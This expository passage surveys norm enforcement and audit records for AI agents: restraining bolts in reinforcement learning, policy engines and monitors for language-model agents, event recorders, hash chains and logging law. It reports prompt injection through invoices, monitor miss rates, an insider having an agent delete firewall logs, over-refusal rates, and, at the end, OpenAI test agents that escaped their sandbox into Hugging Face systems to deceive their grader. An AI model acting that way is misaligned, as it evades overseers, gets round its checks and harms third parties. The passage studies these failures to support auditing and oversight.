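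In another version of the map, the merchant could avoid a second dangerous area only by taking a route that forced it through two others later. The trained agent chose to enter the second area, which is sensible if the aim is to keep the total number of violations low. But a report covering only that moment would list a lawful alternative that the agent had ignored, and the choice would look like disobedience. The agent's excuse is its forecast of later violations, so the report would need to include the long-term estimates for both routes, and somebody would have to check whether they were accurate.

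### Restraining bolts

None of these systems can handle deadlines, because their logic covers only one moment at a time. Restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, can handle deadlines. A restraining bolt pairs a formula about a whole sequence of events with a reward that the agent receives when the formula becomes true.

The obvious use is to reward compliance, but this can go wrong. An agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply, so it can collect rewards by dragging out its task. Normative restraining bolts, which followed in 2024, punish violations instead. For the Milan traffic charge, the formula would be

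◇(enter ∧ (¬pay U midnight)),

where ◇ means "at some point" and U means "until". It is true if a car enters the zone and nobody pays before midnight. A program converts the formula into a small automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton moves to a waiting state when the car enters, returns to the start if the payment arrives, and triggers the punishment if midnight comes first. Afterwards it resets, so that it can detect the next violation.

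The early versions stored a value for every combination of state and action in a table, which is feasible only for small environments. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replace the table with neural networks and test the method on a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. They search for suitable punishments by trying many values.

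They also give up the strict ranking of norms. When every action carries some risk of breaking the most important norm, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore everything else, including its task, to reduce that risk slightly. The Pac-Man that never left its starting position is an extreme case. The designers instead define a measure of how good a policy is overall, under which a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. Neufeld and colleagues report that this improved the agent's overall performance.

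The change makes sense for performance but weakens accountability. In a norm base, "the first norm overrides the second" is a line that anyone can read and dispute. After the change, the relation between the norms depends on a measure that the designers chose and on punishments that a search program found. Somebody harmed by the breach of a minor norm would need both the measure and the punishments to find out how much her interests had counted.

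### What is left of the explanation

When a supervisor filters the moves, the theorem prover's derivation helps determine the agent's action. If the prover derives that Pac-Man must not go north, the supervisor rules out that move and can log the derivation. After norm-guided training, the agent chooses by comparing learned numbers, with no derivation at the time of the decision. According to Neufeld, the only information about the norms left in these numbers is how likely violations are from a given point.

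Neufeld proposes to reconstruct part of the record afterwards. Whenever the agent chooses an action with at least one violation, a reporting module would switch the supervisor back on for that state, count the violations for every possible action and store the result. This would restore the violation report, including the alternatives, with little overhead. But like a derivation that an engineer runs on a recording the next day, the report would show that the merchant broke a norm by fighting, not what in its training led it to fight. Neufeld concedes that in such a case "we are left to wonder" why the agent learned to choose a non-compliant action.

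A related shortcut saves time but leaves even less detail in the record. Neufeld's "normative filter" is a table, calculated before training, that gives the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. It took 484 milliseconds to build for the merchant and cut the time for 3,000 rounds of training from 4,542 milliseconds to 21. The table lists two violations for fighting but doesn't identify the two norms violated. An auditor can identify them by rerunning the theorem prover, as long as the company has kept the version of the norm base it used to build the table.

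An agent with a restraining bolt chooses its actions based on the current state of each automaton, so the automata have to keep running while the agent is at work. A log of their states would show which duty had begun, when it began and when the agent broke it, much like the contract monitor for the engine repairs. However, the definition of a restraining bolt does not require such a log.

The trace of definitions is the weakest, because the 2026 version covers only regulative norms. It assumes that a labelling function supplies terms such as "enter" and "pay", and Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection from images could do this. A neural network would then determine what counts as entering, and there might be no written definition for the driver to contest.

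### Violations that nobody registers

Training on violations is also limited by what the check detects. A missed violation gets a penalty of 0, the same as a compliant action, so training favours compliance only where the check would notice a breach. A car that learned from fines, on a road where a camera covers a single stretch, could learn to slow down for that stretch and speed everywhere else. Its violation log would list fewer violations as it learned, even if its driving on the rest of the road did not improve.

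The game Pac-Man has a small example of such a gap. When Pac-Man collides with a ghost on a power pellet, the agent earns 200 points and gets no penalty, so an agent that could arrange these collisions would have an incentive to do so. There is no sign that any agent learned to do this. The ghosts move at random, which makes the collisions hard to plan, and the best agent in the small maze had only one such collision in 1,000 games.

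In the Pac-Man experiments, the problem is less serious than the speed camera suggests. Before every move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether the ghosts are scared. The agent is therefore always observed, and only a gap in the rules or in these facts can hide a violation. A car's monitor, however, has to work with whatever its sensors pick up.

A stronger reply is to keep the supervisor running after training, as Neufeld recommends anyway. The supervisor removes forbidden actions whatever the agent has learned to prefer. But if it uses the same facts and definitions as the training, it has the same gaps, and neither stopped the best agent from eating one ghost. Closing such a gap requires evidence from another source. In Pac-Man, designers could base an additional penalty on the game's count of ghosts eaten, which goes up whether or not the ghost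 was scared when the supervisor checked the move.

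## Policy engines and audit records for language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

A supervisor can check each of Pac-Man's possible moves because there are at most five, but a language-model agent has no such list. Someone asks it in ordinary language to prepare a report or pay an invoice, and the model works out the steps, calling tools such as a database, an email program or a payment system. The easiest way to give such an agent rules is to write them into its prompt, the text the model receives with the task.

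### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent follows rules in its prompt. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and another model wrote requests intended to make it break a policy, such as a limit on transfer size. The agent made a forbidden call in more than 98 per cent of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13 to 15 per cent with it. With the policy, it also refused about 9 per cent of legitimate requests.

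Ordinary users would presumably cause fewer violations, since they aren't trying to. The more basic problem for an auditor is that when an agent acts lawfully, its log doesn't show whether the rule in its prompt had any influence. The prompt proves only that the model received the rule. Any reasons the model gives when asked have the same weakness as the taxi's reason for speeding. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) add in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes violations less likely but can't stop an agent that tries to act against it.

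Designers have therefore moved the decision to allow an action to the point where the agent calls a tool. The request has a fixed form at that point, such as "pay 40,000 dollars to this account", and a separate program can refuse it regardless of the model's conclusions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Cisco have built products on this principle. A joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommends checking every call, not just the agent's set-up when it starts.

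The governors in AMELI's electronic institutions worked this way before language models existed. Ghoroghi (2026) observes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that recent work on agents has begun to rebuild parts of this older research, largely without drawing on it.

### One payment through AgenticRei

AgenticRei is a policy engine that Joshi and colleagues presented in June 2026. Its rules use Rei, an older policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers. Suppose an agent at a bank wants to pay a supplier 40,000 dollars, and the bank's treasury has approved the payment. Under one of the paper's example policies, the request would go through three steps:

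1. **Extract.** Software between the agent and the payment system intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject (the payments agent), an action (execute a payment) and a resource (this transaction). It labels the transaction "high-value". It also collects any credentials and discards those from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** The engine looks for rules that match. One prohibits the agent from making high-value payments, and another permits payments with the treasury's approval. A priority rule ranks the permission above the prohibition, so the verdict is "permit".
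3. **Apply.** The payment goes ahead. With the result, the agent receives a new duty: to file a report with FinCEN, the American financial-crime authority, within 15 days.

The language model has no part in the policy engine's decision, so if an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and the agent attempts a high-value payment without approval, the engine still refuses the payment. The engine does not stop an attack that makes the agent misuse a permission it already has.

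If no rule permits an action, the verdict is "default deny". The verdict is the same if the engine times out or crashes. This is cautious, but if the log contains only the verdict, a reader can't tell whether a permission was missing or the engine failed. The red-light derivation had the same problem, because it didn't show whether the turn was unsafe or a sensor had failed.

### Duties, waivers, priorities and classes

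The duty to report is an obligation attached to a permission, so it arises only because the agent was allowed to pay. AgenticRei records the duty with its deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes. Joshi and colleagues have not yet decided what evidence should show that a duty has been fulfilled. They plan to use digitally signed receipts, in this case from FinCEN. Unlike Heathhedge's message about the engine, such a receipt would not come from the party that owes the duty.

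Rei's term for a waiver is "dispensation". In the example, the agent doesn't have to report payments made to exempt payees. Unlike the waiver for the taxi with a sick passenger, a dispensation removes the duty, so there is no breach to record.

A priority rule is a named entry in the norm base, and a higher authority can control who may change it. Another example policy bans the export of regulated data, with an exception that applies only when an agent has approval from a compliance authority named in the policy.

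Rules can also refer to classes. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results if the class hierarchy lists them as a kind of protected health information. Such entries are constitutive norms, and adding one extends every rule about the class. But moving genetic test results out of the class lifts the ban on them without changing any rule, although the agent would still need a permission to read them. An auditor therefore needs to know who had the power to edit the hierarchy, as with the one-metre limit for the car.

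### The comparison with Rego and Cedar

Joshi and colleagues argue that current policy engines mostly cannot express such policies. Their main targets are Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which comes from Amazon. They make four complaints:

- Neither language has a construct for obligations. An author who wants one has to write a separate rule that checks whether, for example, somebody logged an earlier access.
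- Neither lets an author rank one named rule above another. In Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, and the Open Policy Agent relies on the order in which it loads policies.
- Authors have to list every type of protected record and keep the list up to date.
- Authors have to specify outside the policy whose credentials count.

"Cannot express" seems too strong for some of this. A Rego rule can return structured data, so it could return "permitted, and notify the security officer", though other software would have to track the duty. Cedar rules can refer to groups of resources, and an author could write "unless the treasury has approved" into the ban on high-value payments. ODRL requires the same workaround for a right turn on red.

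The argument about priorities is stronger when applied to audit records. If a permission wins only because the engine loaded it later, an auditor has no rule to dispute. However, Joshi and colleagues did not encode the same policy in all three languages, so how much their approach helps in practice is still untested.

### Checking the payment policy

The printed payment policy differs from its description, much as LegalRuleML's example differed from the Australian statute.

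The engine denies anything that no policy permits, and this policy permits payments only with the treasury's approval. Unless another policy allowed it, the agent could not make even a 20-dollar payment without that approval, although the ban covers only high-value payments.

The description applies the duty to report only to payments above a regulatory threshold, but the code applies it to every payment the treasury approves.

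The policy also doesn't specify the amount above which a payment counts as high-value. The extraction software applies that label before the engine evaluates the payment, so the threshold is presumably in that software. Joshi and colleagues present the policy as a remedy for "authority creep", in which a company gradually lets an agent do more without anybody deciding that it should. They argue that raising the threshold would now require a policy change that somebody has to authorise. If the threshold is in the extraction software, an engineer could raise it without changing the policy.

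### The audit record

AgenticRei writes a record of every decision. For the 40,000-dollar payment, it would look roughly like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Field | Entry | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Matched rule | Permission for payments with treasury approval | The facts that made the rule apply |
| Credential issuers | Treasury authority | Proof that the treasury issued the credential |
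| Hash of the rule set | 7c41e9… | The rule files that produce this hash |
| Time taken | 8 milliseconds | Nothing further |
| Attributes | "amount", "payee" | The amount and the payee |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. If the bank gives an auditor its March rules, she can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the record. A recorded hash would have helped in the case of the right turn on red, where an engineer reran March's data under later rules. But nobody can reconstruct the rules from the hash, so the bank must also keep every version of the files. The auditor should also check that the hash covers the class hierarchy and the extraction software, because a change to either can change a verdict.

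Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The record contains attribute names but not their values, so nobody can rerun the decision from the record alone. New entries go at the end of the log, but the log is not tamper-evident, so somebody could alter it without leaving a trace (the next section covers logs that prevent this).

The prototype also only simulates the credential check. It compares the issuer's name with the names trusted under the policy but doesn't verify a digital signature. An entry of "treasury authority" therefore shows that the request contained the treasury's name, not that the treasury approved anything.

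In preliminary tests on a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the reasoning. The paper doesn't give the number of rules or requests, so these timings are weak evidence of how the engine would perform in a large company.

### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that holds an agent's rules together with the evidence the agent must record. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource and a condition, and it allows the action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. The card must also name an owner and a version, whereas LegalRuleML makes even the author optional.

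The "evidence required" field, one of the two that matter most for accountability, lists what the system has to store when it applies a rule. In the card for a bank's payment agent, this includes the result of the customer's identity check, a risk score and a reference number for any escalation. The log also contains the amount of each payment, which AgenticRei leaves out. However, the evidence field is optional for each rule in the schema excerpt that Mavračić prints.

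The "exceptions" field covers temporary departures from a rule. Each exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. For example, a card for a medical triage assistant contains a 12-hour override for remote clinics that requires a reference to two people's approval, so an auditor would know whom to ask about it.

A validator checks each card for missing fields and some inconsistencies, such as keeping logs for less time than the interval between reviews. But a valid card can still contain contradictory rules. The bank's card allows payments of up to 2,000 pounds to a known payee if the risk score is low and the other listed checks pass, but requires escalation if the customer's location doesn't match. A payment of 1,500 pounds to a known payee from an unexpected location can meet the conditions of both rules, and neither rule has a priority. None of the three rules in the paper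 covers a payment of 500 pounds to a new payee.

The bank's card sets a retention period of 90 days, so a customer who complained after four months might find the evidence gone.

The card's effect depends on what enforces it. Mavračić describes gateways that could enforce it, but also agents that read their own cards and decide whether their actions comply. If a language model reads the card as text, the card is just a well-organised prompt. Translating cards into Rego or Cedar, which would let an existing engine enforce them, is future work.

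### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

AgenticRei evaluates one action at a time, which is not enough for some rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with a budget of 200 dollars. Each item it buys may be within the budget, but the total can exceed it.

Kaptein and colleagues make the sequence of steps, which they call a path, the basis of every decision. One of their examples concerns an agent that may read confidential files and may send email. Suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10:

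| Step | On its own | In this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on a pending deal, sensitivity 8 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a market summary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the summary to an outside client | Allowed | Stopped or sent to a person for approval |

Ordinary access control can't distinguish this email from a harmless one because it checks only the agent's identity and the type of action. A content filter might also miss the problem if the summary uses information about the deal without mentioning it.

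Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent, P the path so far, s\* the proposed action and Σ a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that the action violates the policy. For external messages, one of their policies divides the highest sensitivity that the agent has accessed by the maximum possible, so the email scores 8/10 = 0.8.

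The shared record is necessary when two agents are involved. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' information from its traders. If the advisers' agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the traders' agent, the bank may have violated that requirement even though each agent followed its own rules.

The engine combines the scores of all policies with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

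If a second policy gives the email a score of 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The company sets the total at which the engine pauses or blocks an action. One drawback is that low scores add up. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a total of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. An auditor who asked which rule the agent had broken would then get no clear answer.

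The formula also treats the scores as independent probabilities, which they are not yet. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prototype from Kyvvu, a company with which they are affiliated. Its scores indicate only how serious a concern is, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of such emails violate the policy.

The proposed audit record is much fuller than AgenticRei's. It contains the agent, the whole path, the shared record, the proposed action, the score and the engine's response. Policies must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor with the record and the right version of the policies can therefore recalculate every decision. However, the log also contains the confidential data that the policies protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest separating the decisions, which many people could inspect, from the contents of each step, which only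 investigators could see.

Even this record can be incomplete. If the agent writes a program and runs it as a single step, the engine may not record what the program does. An agent that can run code might also contact an outside service without going through the engine. The log is complete only if the company has blocked such routes, and an auditor would have to verify that separately.

### Language models as monitors

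All these engines need somebody to encode the rules. A language model can read a rule in ordinary English, so several groups have tested whether a model could replace the engine.

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 generated short stories about a family at home. The models had to say whether anybody had broken any of ten household rules, and human readers supplied the correct answers. The best model, ChatGPT-4, was right in 86 per cent of cases. It raised a false alarm in only 4 per cent of the cases without a violation, but missed 51 per cent of the violations. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so always answering "no violation" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time.

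The models did worse on obligations than on prohibitions. ChatGPT-4 scored 82.5 per cent on obligations, such as answering the phone, and 90.25 per cent on prohibitions, such as not entering an occupied bathroom. He et al. suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the training text. It may also be harder to notice that something didn't happen. They had to state in the prompt that any event not mentioned in the story did not occur, which is similar to Prolog's negation as failure.

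The models could also answer "cannot be determined", but He and colleagues counted this as "no". This merges the verdicts "undefined" and "no violation".

Later tests gave higher scores, partly on easier tasks. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models eight questions about each of 30 stories, each about a single familiar norm, such as not littering. The models averaged 95.33 per cent on the written stories and 83.58 per cent on comic strips of the same stories. They had the most trouble, with a median score of 75 per cent, when a character punished bystanders for not punishing a violation. The best model, GPT-4o, had also written the stories, and two of the researchers supplied the reference answers.

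Wen and colleagues built a much larger test from recordings of agents using websites, with almost 60,000 pairs of a policy and a sequence of actions. Some models with around 70 billion parameters scored above 88 per cent, while small models with 3 to 8 billion scored between 61 and 69 per cent. When people rechecked 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the official answer on only 89.8 per cent, so differences between the best models may partly reflect errors in the official answers. Existing safety filters often passed clear violations because they are designed to detect dangerous content, and an order for wine may break a company's purchasing rules without being dangerous.

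### Misses and false alarms

Shang and colleagues provide the most useful figures on errors, because they report missed violations and wrongly blocked requests separately. Every forbidden call in their test used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a monitor had to check details such as the amount or the owner of a record. These are results from their main test set:

| Monitor | Episodes in which a violation got through | Legitimate episodes with a refusal |
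|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, trained by Wen and colleagues | 32.52% | 2.80% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.64% | 15.14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Qwen3-14B, after ten rounds of training on such cases | 8.22% | 7.48% |

The comparison is not exact, because the agent in the top row could reconsider its own actions, while the other monitors judged calls by an agent that had not received the policy. PolicyGuard-4B let about a third of the attacks succeed, although its designers had reported strong results on their own test. A company would need to test a monitor on the company's own policies before relying on it.

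Even the best monitor let through about one attack in twelve. The test included only cases that an ordinary program could decide by checking the encoded rule, so it doesn't show how well the monitor handles vague rules, where a company would need it most. A bank that has encoded its transfer limit doesn't need a language model to enforce it. Shang and colleagues accept that deployers can use such checks directly, and they intend the trained monitor for policies that exist only as text.

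### Coverage, repeatability and explanation

Language models cover more cases than rule engines. A model can classify an email as "unprofessional" without a definition of the word, and it can apply a new policy the day someone writes it. A rule engine applies only the rules people have encoded, and only to facts that other software has extracted.

Rule engines are better than language models at repeating a verdict. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether earlier cases affect a model's later decisions. Thirteen fairly small models worked through queues of ten items, such as files to delete, in which the seventh was off limits, for example because of a legal hold. Each queue had two versions, one with an ordinary item in third place and the other with an item that resembled the restricted one. As the title indicates, a correct decision about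 the earlier item could lead a model to break the rule later. A rule that checks each file for a legal hold gives the same verdict regardless of the other files in the queue. To reproduce a model's verdict, an auditor would need the exact model, its settings and everything it had read.

The quality of the explanations is harder to compare. An engine can name the rule it applied, and if it also records the full derivation, an auditor can check every step. AgenticRei's record contains only the rule. A model can write a clearer explanation for the person affected. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge an agent's actions under a policy that the user supplies. Each training example pairs a case with an explanation and a full list of the broken rules. Such a list gives an auditor something specific to check. Their 4-billion-parameter model gave the right yes-or-no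 verdict in 89.30 per cent of cases on one test and 71.82 per cent on another, but a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the explanation reflects how the model reached it.

The two approaches can also work together. A model could classify an email as confidential, and an engine could then apply the company's rules for confidential email. Kaptein and colleagues would record the model's judgement as one more step in the path. An auditor could then dispute the classification separately, just as they could dispute the gap of 0.80 metres at the red light.

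### Examples, benchmarks and deployment

None of the results above comes from an organisation using one of these systems in its daily work. The closest is *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the rules stated in an agent's "skills" (packages of instructions for particular tasks). Its main test used 152 runs, 72 of which broke a rule, but the runs were recordings and replays of benchmark tasks.

| System or study | Evidence so far |
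|---|---|
| AgenticRei | Five example policies, a prototype and timings on one machine |
| Policy Cards | Example cards for banking, triage and defence |
| Policies on paths | Worked examples, and a company prototype without reported results |
| *VIGIL* | 152 recorded or replayed runs |
| Shang and colleagues | 1,374 test episodes in simulated environments |
| Wen and colleagues | Nearly 60,000 pairs from 733 recorded runs on test websites |
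| Feng and colleagues | Two benchmarks |
| He and colleagues | 80 generated stories |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 30 written stories and 30 comic strips |

The designs with the most detailed proposals for audit records thus have the least experimental evidence, while the larger tests mostly measure whether a monitor reaches the right verdict. Testing the records themselves would be fairly simple. A company could give an outsider the log entries for a sample of disputed decisions, along with the rules in force at the time, and see how many verdicts the outsider could reproduce. AgenticRei's current record omits the amount the agent paid, so the outsider would first have to get it from the bank.

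## Event recorders, logging duties and the incidents of 2026

Even if a bank supplies the amounts missing from its agent's log, outsiders still have to trust that nobody has edited the records. Air accident investigators are in a better position, because aircraft carry protected flight recorders and a public body usually analyses their contents. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the British robot ethics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry an equivalent recorder.

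### A flight recorder for robots

Their ethical black box would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that deal with people, such as a companion robot in a care home. The recorder can be a separate device or software. It stores sensor and motor data along with the control program's decisions, for use after near misses as well as accidents. The right turn on red hurt nobody, so a recorder that saved data only after a crash would contain nothing about it.

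Winfield and colleagues offered the standard as a first draft for discussion, and *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) calls it a draft a year later. None of the three kinds of data is a rule, so a stored decision to turn right could show an investigator when the car decided, but not whether its limit for a safe gap that day was one metre or half a metre.

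IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, includes event recorders in a broader transparency scheme for autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for separate groups, including users, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For investigators, the higher levels require a record of the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions. The standard doesn't set the level a product needs, so a customer or regulator has to specify one.

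### How a hash chain exposes an altered record

A recorder is more useful if nobody can quietly edit it afterwards. The usual technique is a hash chain, which combines each new record with the hash of everything before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. For the right turn on red, three records might look like this (the hashes are invented):

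| i | Record r_i | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:14:02, light red, car stationary | H(h_0 ‖ r_1) = 5e1a… |
| 2 | 08:14:05, gap to nearest object 0.80 m | H(5e1a… ‖ r_2) = c930… |
| 3 | 08:14:06, right turn begins | H(c930… ‖ r_3) = 72bf… |

Suppose somebody at the car company changes 0.80 to 1.20 after the pedestrian complains. An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets a value other than c930…, so she knows that the record or its hash has changed. To hide this, the person would have to replace the second hash and then the third, because changing the second makes the third wrong. The chain would then be consistent again.

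If the company had sent 72bf… to a regulator on the evening of the turn, the regulator could still detect the change, because the rewritten chain ends in a different hash. Someone outside the company therefore needs to hold a copy of the chain's latest hash. Otherwise, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes to match. The copy also exposes the removal of the last record, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that passes every check.

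A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the gap measurement never reached the recorder, the log would go straight from the red light to the turn, and every hash would be correct. Designers can reduce this problem by having the recorder write an entry at fixed intervals, say every tenth of a second, so that missing entries show when it was off, though not what happened meanwhile. A chain also can't expose a false reading from a faulty scanner.

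Privacy law can also require a company to delete a record, and deleting r_2 from this chain would leave the auditor unable to check its second hash. The company can instead chain a hash of each record and store the contents separately. It can then delete the contents and keep the hash. The auditor can still check the order of the remaining entries and see that there was once a record in second place. Very short contents, such as a number plate, need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise anybody could hash every possible plate until one matched.

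### Which laws require a record of the rules

Most current rules on logging concern events. The table includes a non-binding advisory, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners.

| Instrument | What somebody must record | Does the record include the rules in force? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
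| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system | No, though separate documentation describes the system's logic | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping | Activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures | Only through the software version | 2021 |
| California's recorder for autonomous vehicles | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | No | Already in force |
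| California's notice of noncompliance | An alleged traffic violation | The notice identifies the traffic law, but not the car's encoded version of it | 1 July 2026 |
| Joint advisory on agents | Agents' actions, tool use and changes of privilege | Only partly, through records of who granted which privileges | Recommendation since 1 May 2026 |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The 90-day limit that Mavračić's card sets for a bank's payment agent would be too short if the agent counted as high-risk.

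Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list omits the threshold above which two faces count as a match. That threshold is a constitutive norm, and a wrongly identified person would have good reason to dispute it.

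An auditor might find it in the technical documentation, which must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and relevant changes. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log entry to say which version of the system produced it. The auditor would have to match entries to versions by date, and could pick the wrong version if a company installs an update in one city a week before another.

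### Later dates and exceptions for products

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start in December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. For products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.

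The amendment also lets the Commission limit particular duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for some of these products where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties. It could therefore remove a product's logging duty before that duty applied. Because the condition concerns protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, it would be open to interpretation whether a product law that prevents accidents well but requires poorer logs provides "equivalent" protection.

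Cars belong to a different group of products. Only a few of the amended Act's articles apply to that group, and none of them covers logging. If the car had turned at a red light in Paris, an investigator would need to look at vehicle law instead.

### What an automated car has to store

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Their recorder stores each event the regulation lists, with its time and, where relevant, its cause, such as the driver overriding the system. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable, which is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a record of the rules the system was following. If the manufacturer has kept each version, an engineer can look up the smallest gap the system treated as safe, but the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to write that limit as a separate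 rule that a court could read.

California's duty is narrower. Under section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, an autonomous vehicle must have a separate mechanism that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format. The manufacturer must keep this data for three years. The right turn on red involved no collision, so the law would not have guaranteed the pedestrian any sensor data when she complained a week later.

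A notice of noncompliance fills part of this gap. It is a violation report in which a police officer records the alleged violation and its date, time and place. Because the officer observes the car from outside, the notice can cover a violation that the car's own monitor failed to detect. But in the pedestrian's case, no officer was at the corner. A notice also cites the traffic law, so the Department of Motor Vehicles can't tell from it whether the car misread the scene, applied a badly encoded rule or failed to follow a correct one, and has to get that information from the manufacturer.

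### The 2026 advisory on agents

The joint advisory is the most specific of these texts on how to log the actions of language-model agents. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies. The advisory recommends logging by default, with records of the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved and its exchanges with other agents. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems whose results can be compared.

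Much of the advice is about protecting logs from the agent. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies therefore recommend running agents in areas with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

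A second scenario is harder to solve by protecting files. Attackers take over a simple tool that a procurement agent uses, and through it they change contracts and approve payments in the agent's name. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. A hash chain would confirm that nobody had altered the log, which might even delay detection.

The advisory recommends explicit lists of forbidden actions, integrity checks on an agent's constraints, comparison of its current goals with an approved baseline, and a record of who delegated which privileges. But it doesn't recommend that operators store with each decision the rules that applied to it. Joshi and colleagues read the advisory as a call for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. An auditor who knows who gave the bank's agent access to the payment system still can't tell which payments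 the rules allowed that day, so AgenticRei also records a hash of its rules.

The agencies admit that logging everything makes it hard to find anything important, because an agent's long chains of reasoning and repetitive data produce huge logs. Two months after the agencies published this warning, investigators had to work with logs of this kind.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that could not be completed by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to deceive the program they expected to grade them. OpenAI published a technical report in August, together with a separate investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which worked with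 a researcher from Redwood Research.

The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring had produced relevant alerts before it:

| Date | What the monitoring showed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the research network | Responders traced this to a test run and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server for software packages | Took the server offline, preserved its storage, changed the agents' access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
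| 19 July | Accounts belonging to the package server were behaving unusually | Stopped the active test runs and investigated |
| 20 July | Files the agents had stored elsewhere contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them |

The alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came eight days after the intrusion began, and it took OpenAI nine days to link its own agents to it. Hugging Face had already cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

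The alert of 19 July concerned only the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The link to Hugging Face came from comparing the two companies' separate records. Besides the credentials, both investigations had found the same outside storage account, and Hugging Face's data contained the address of OpenAI's package server. Neither company could have established the link from its own logs alone. For the speeding taxi, too, the best evidence came from records the taxi didn't control, such as the hospital's.

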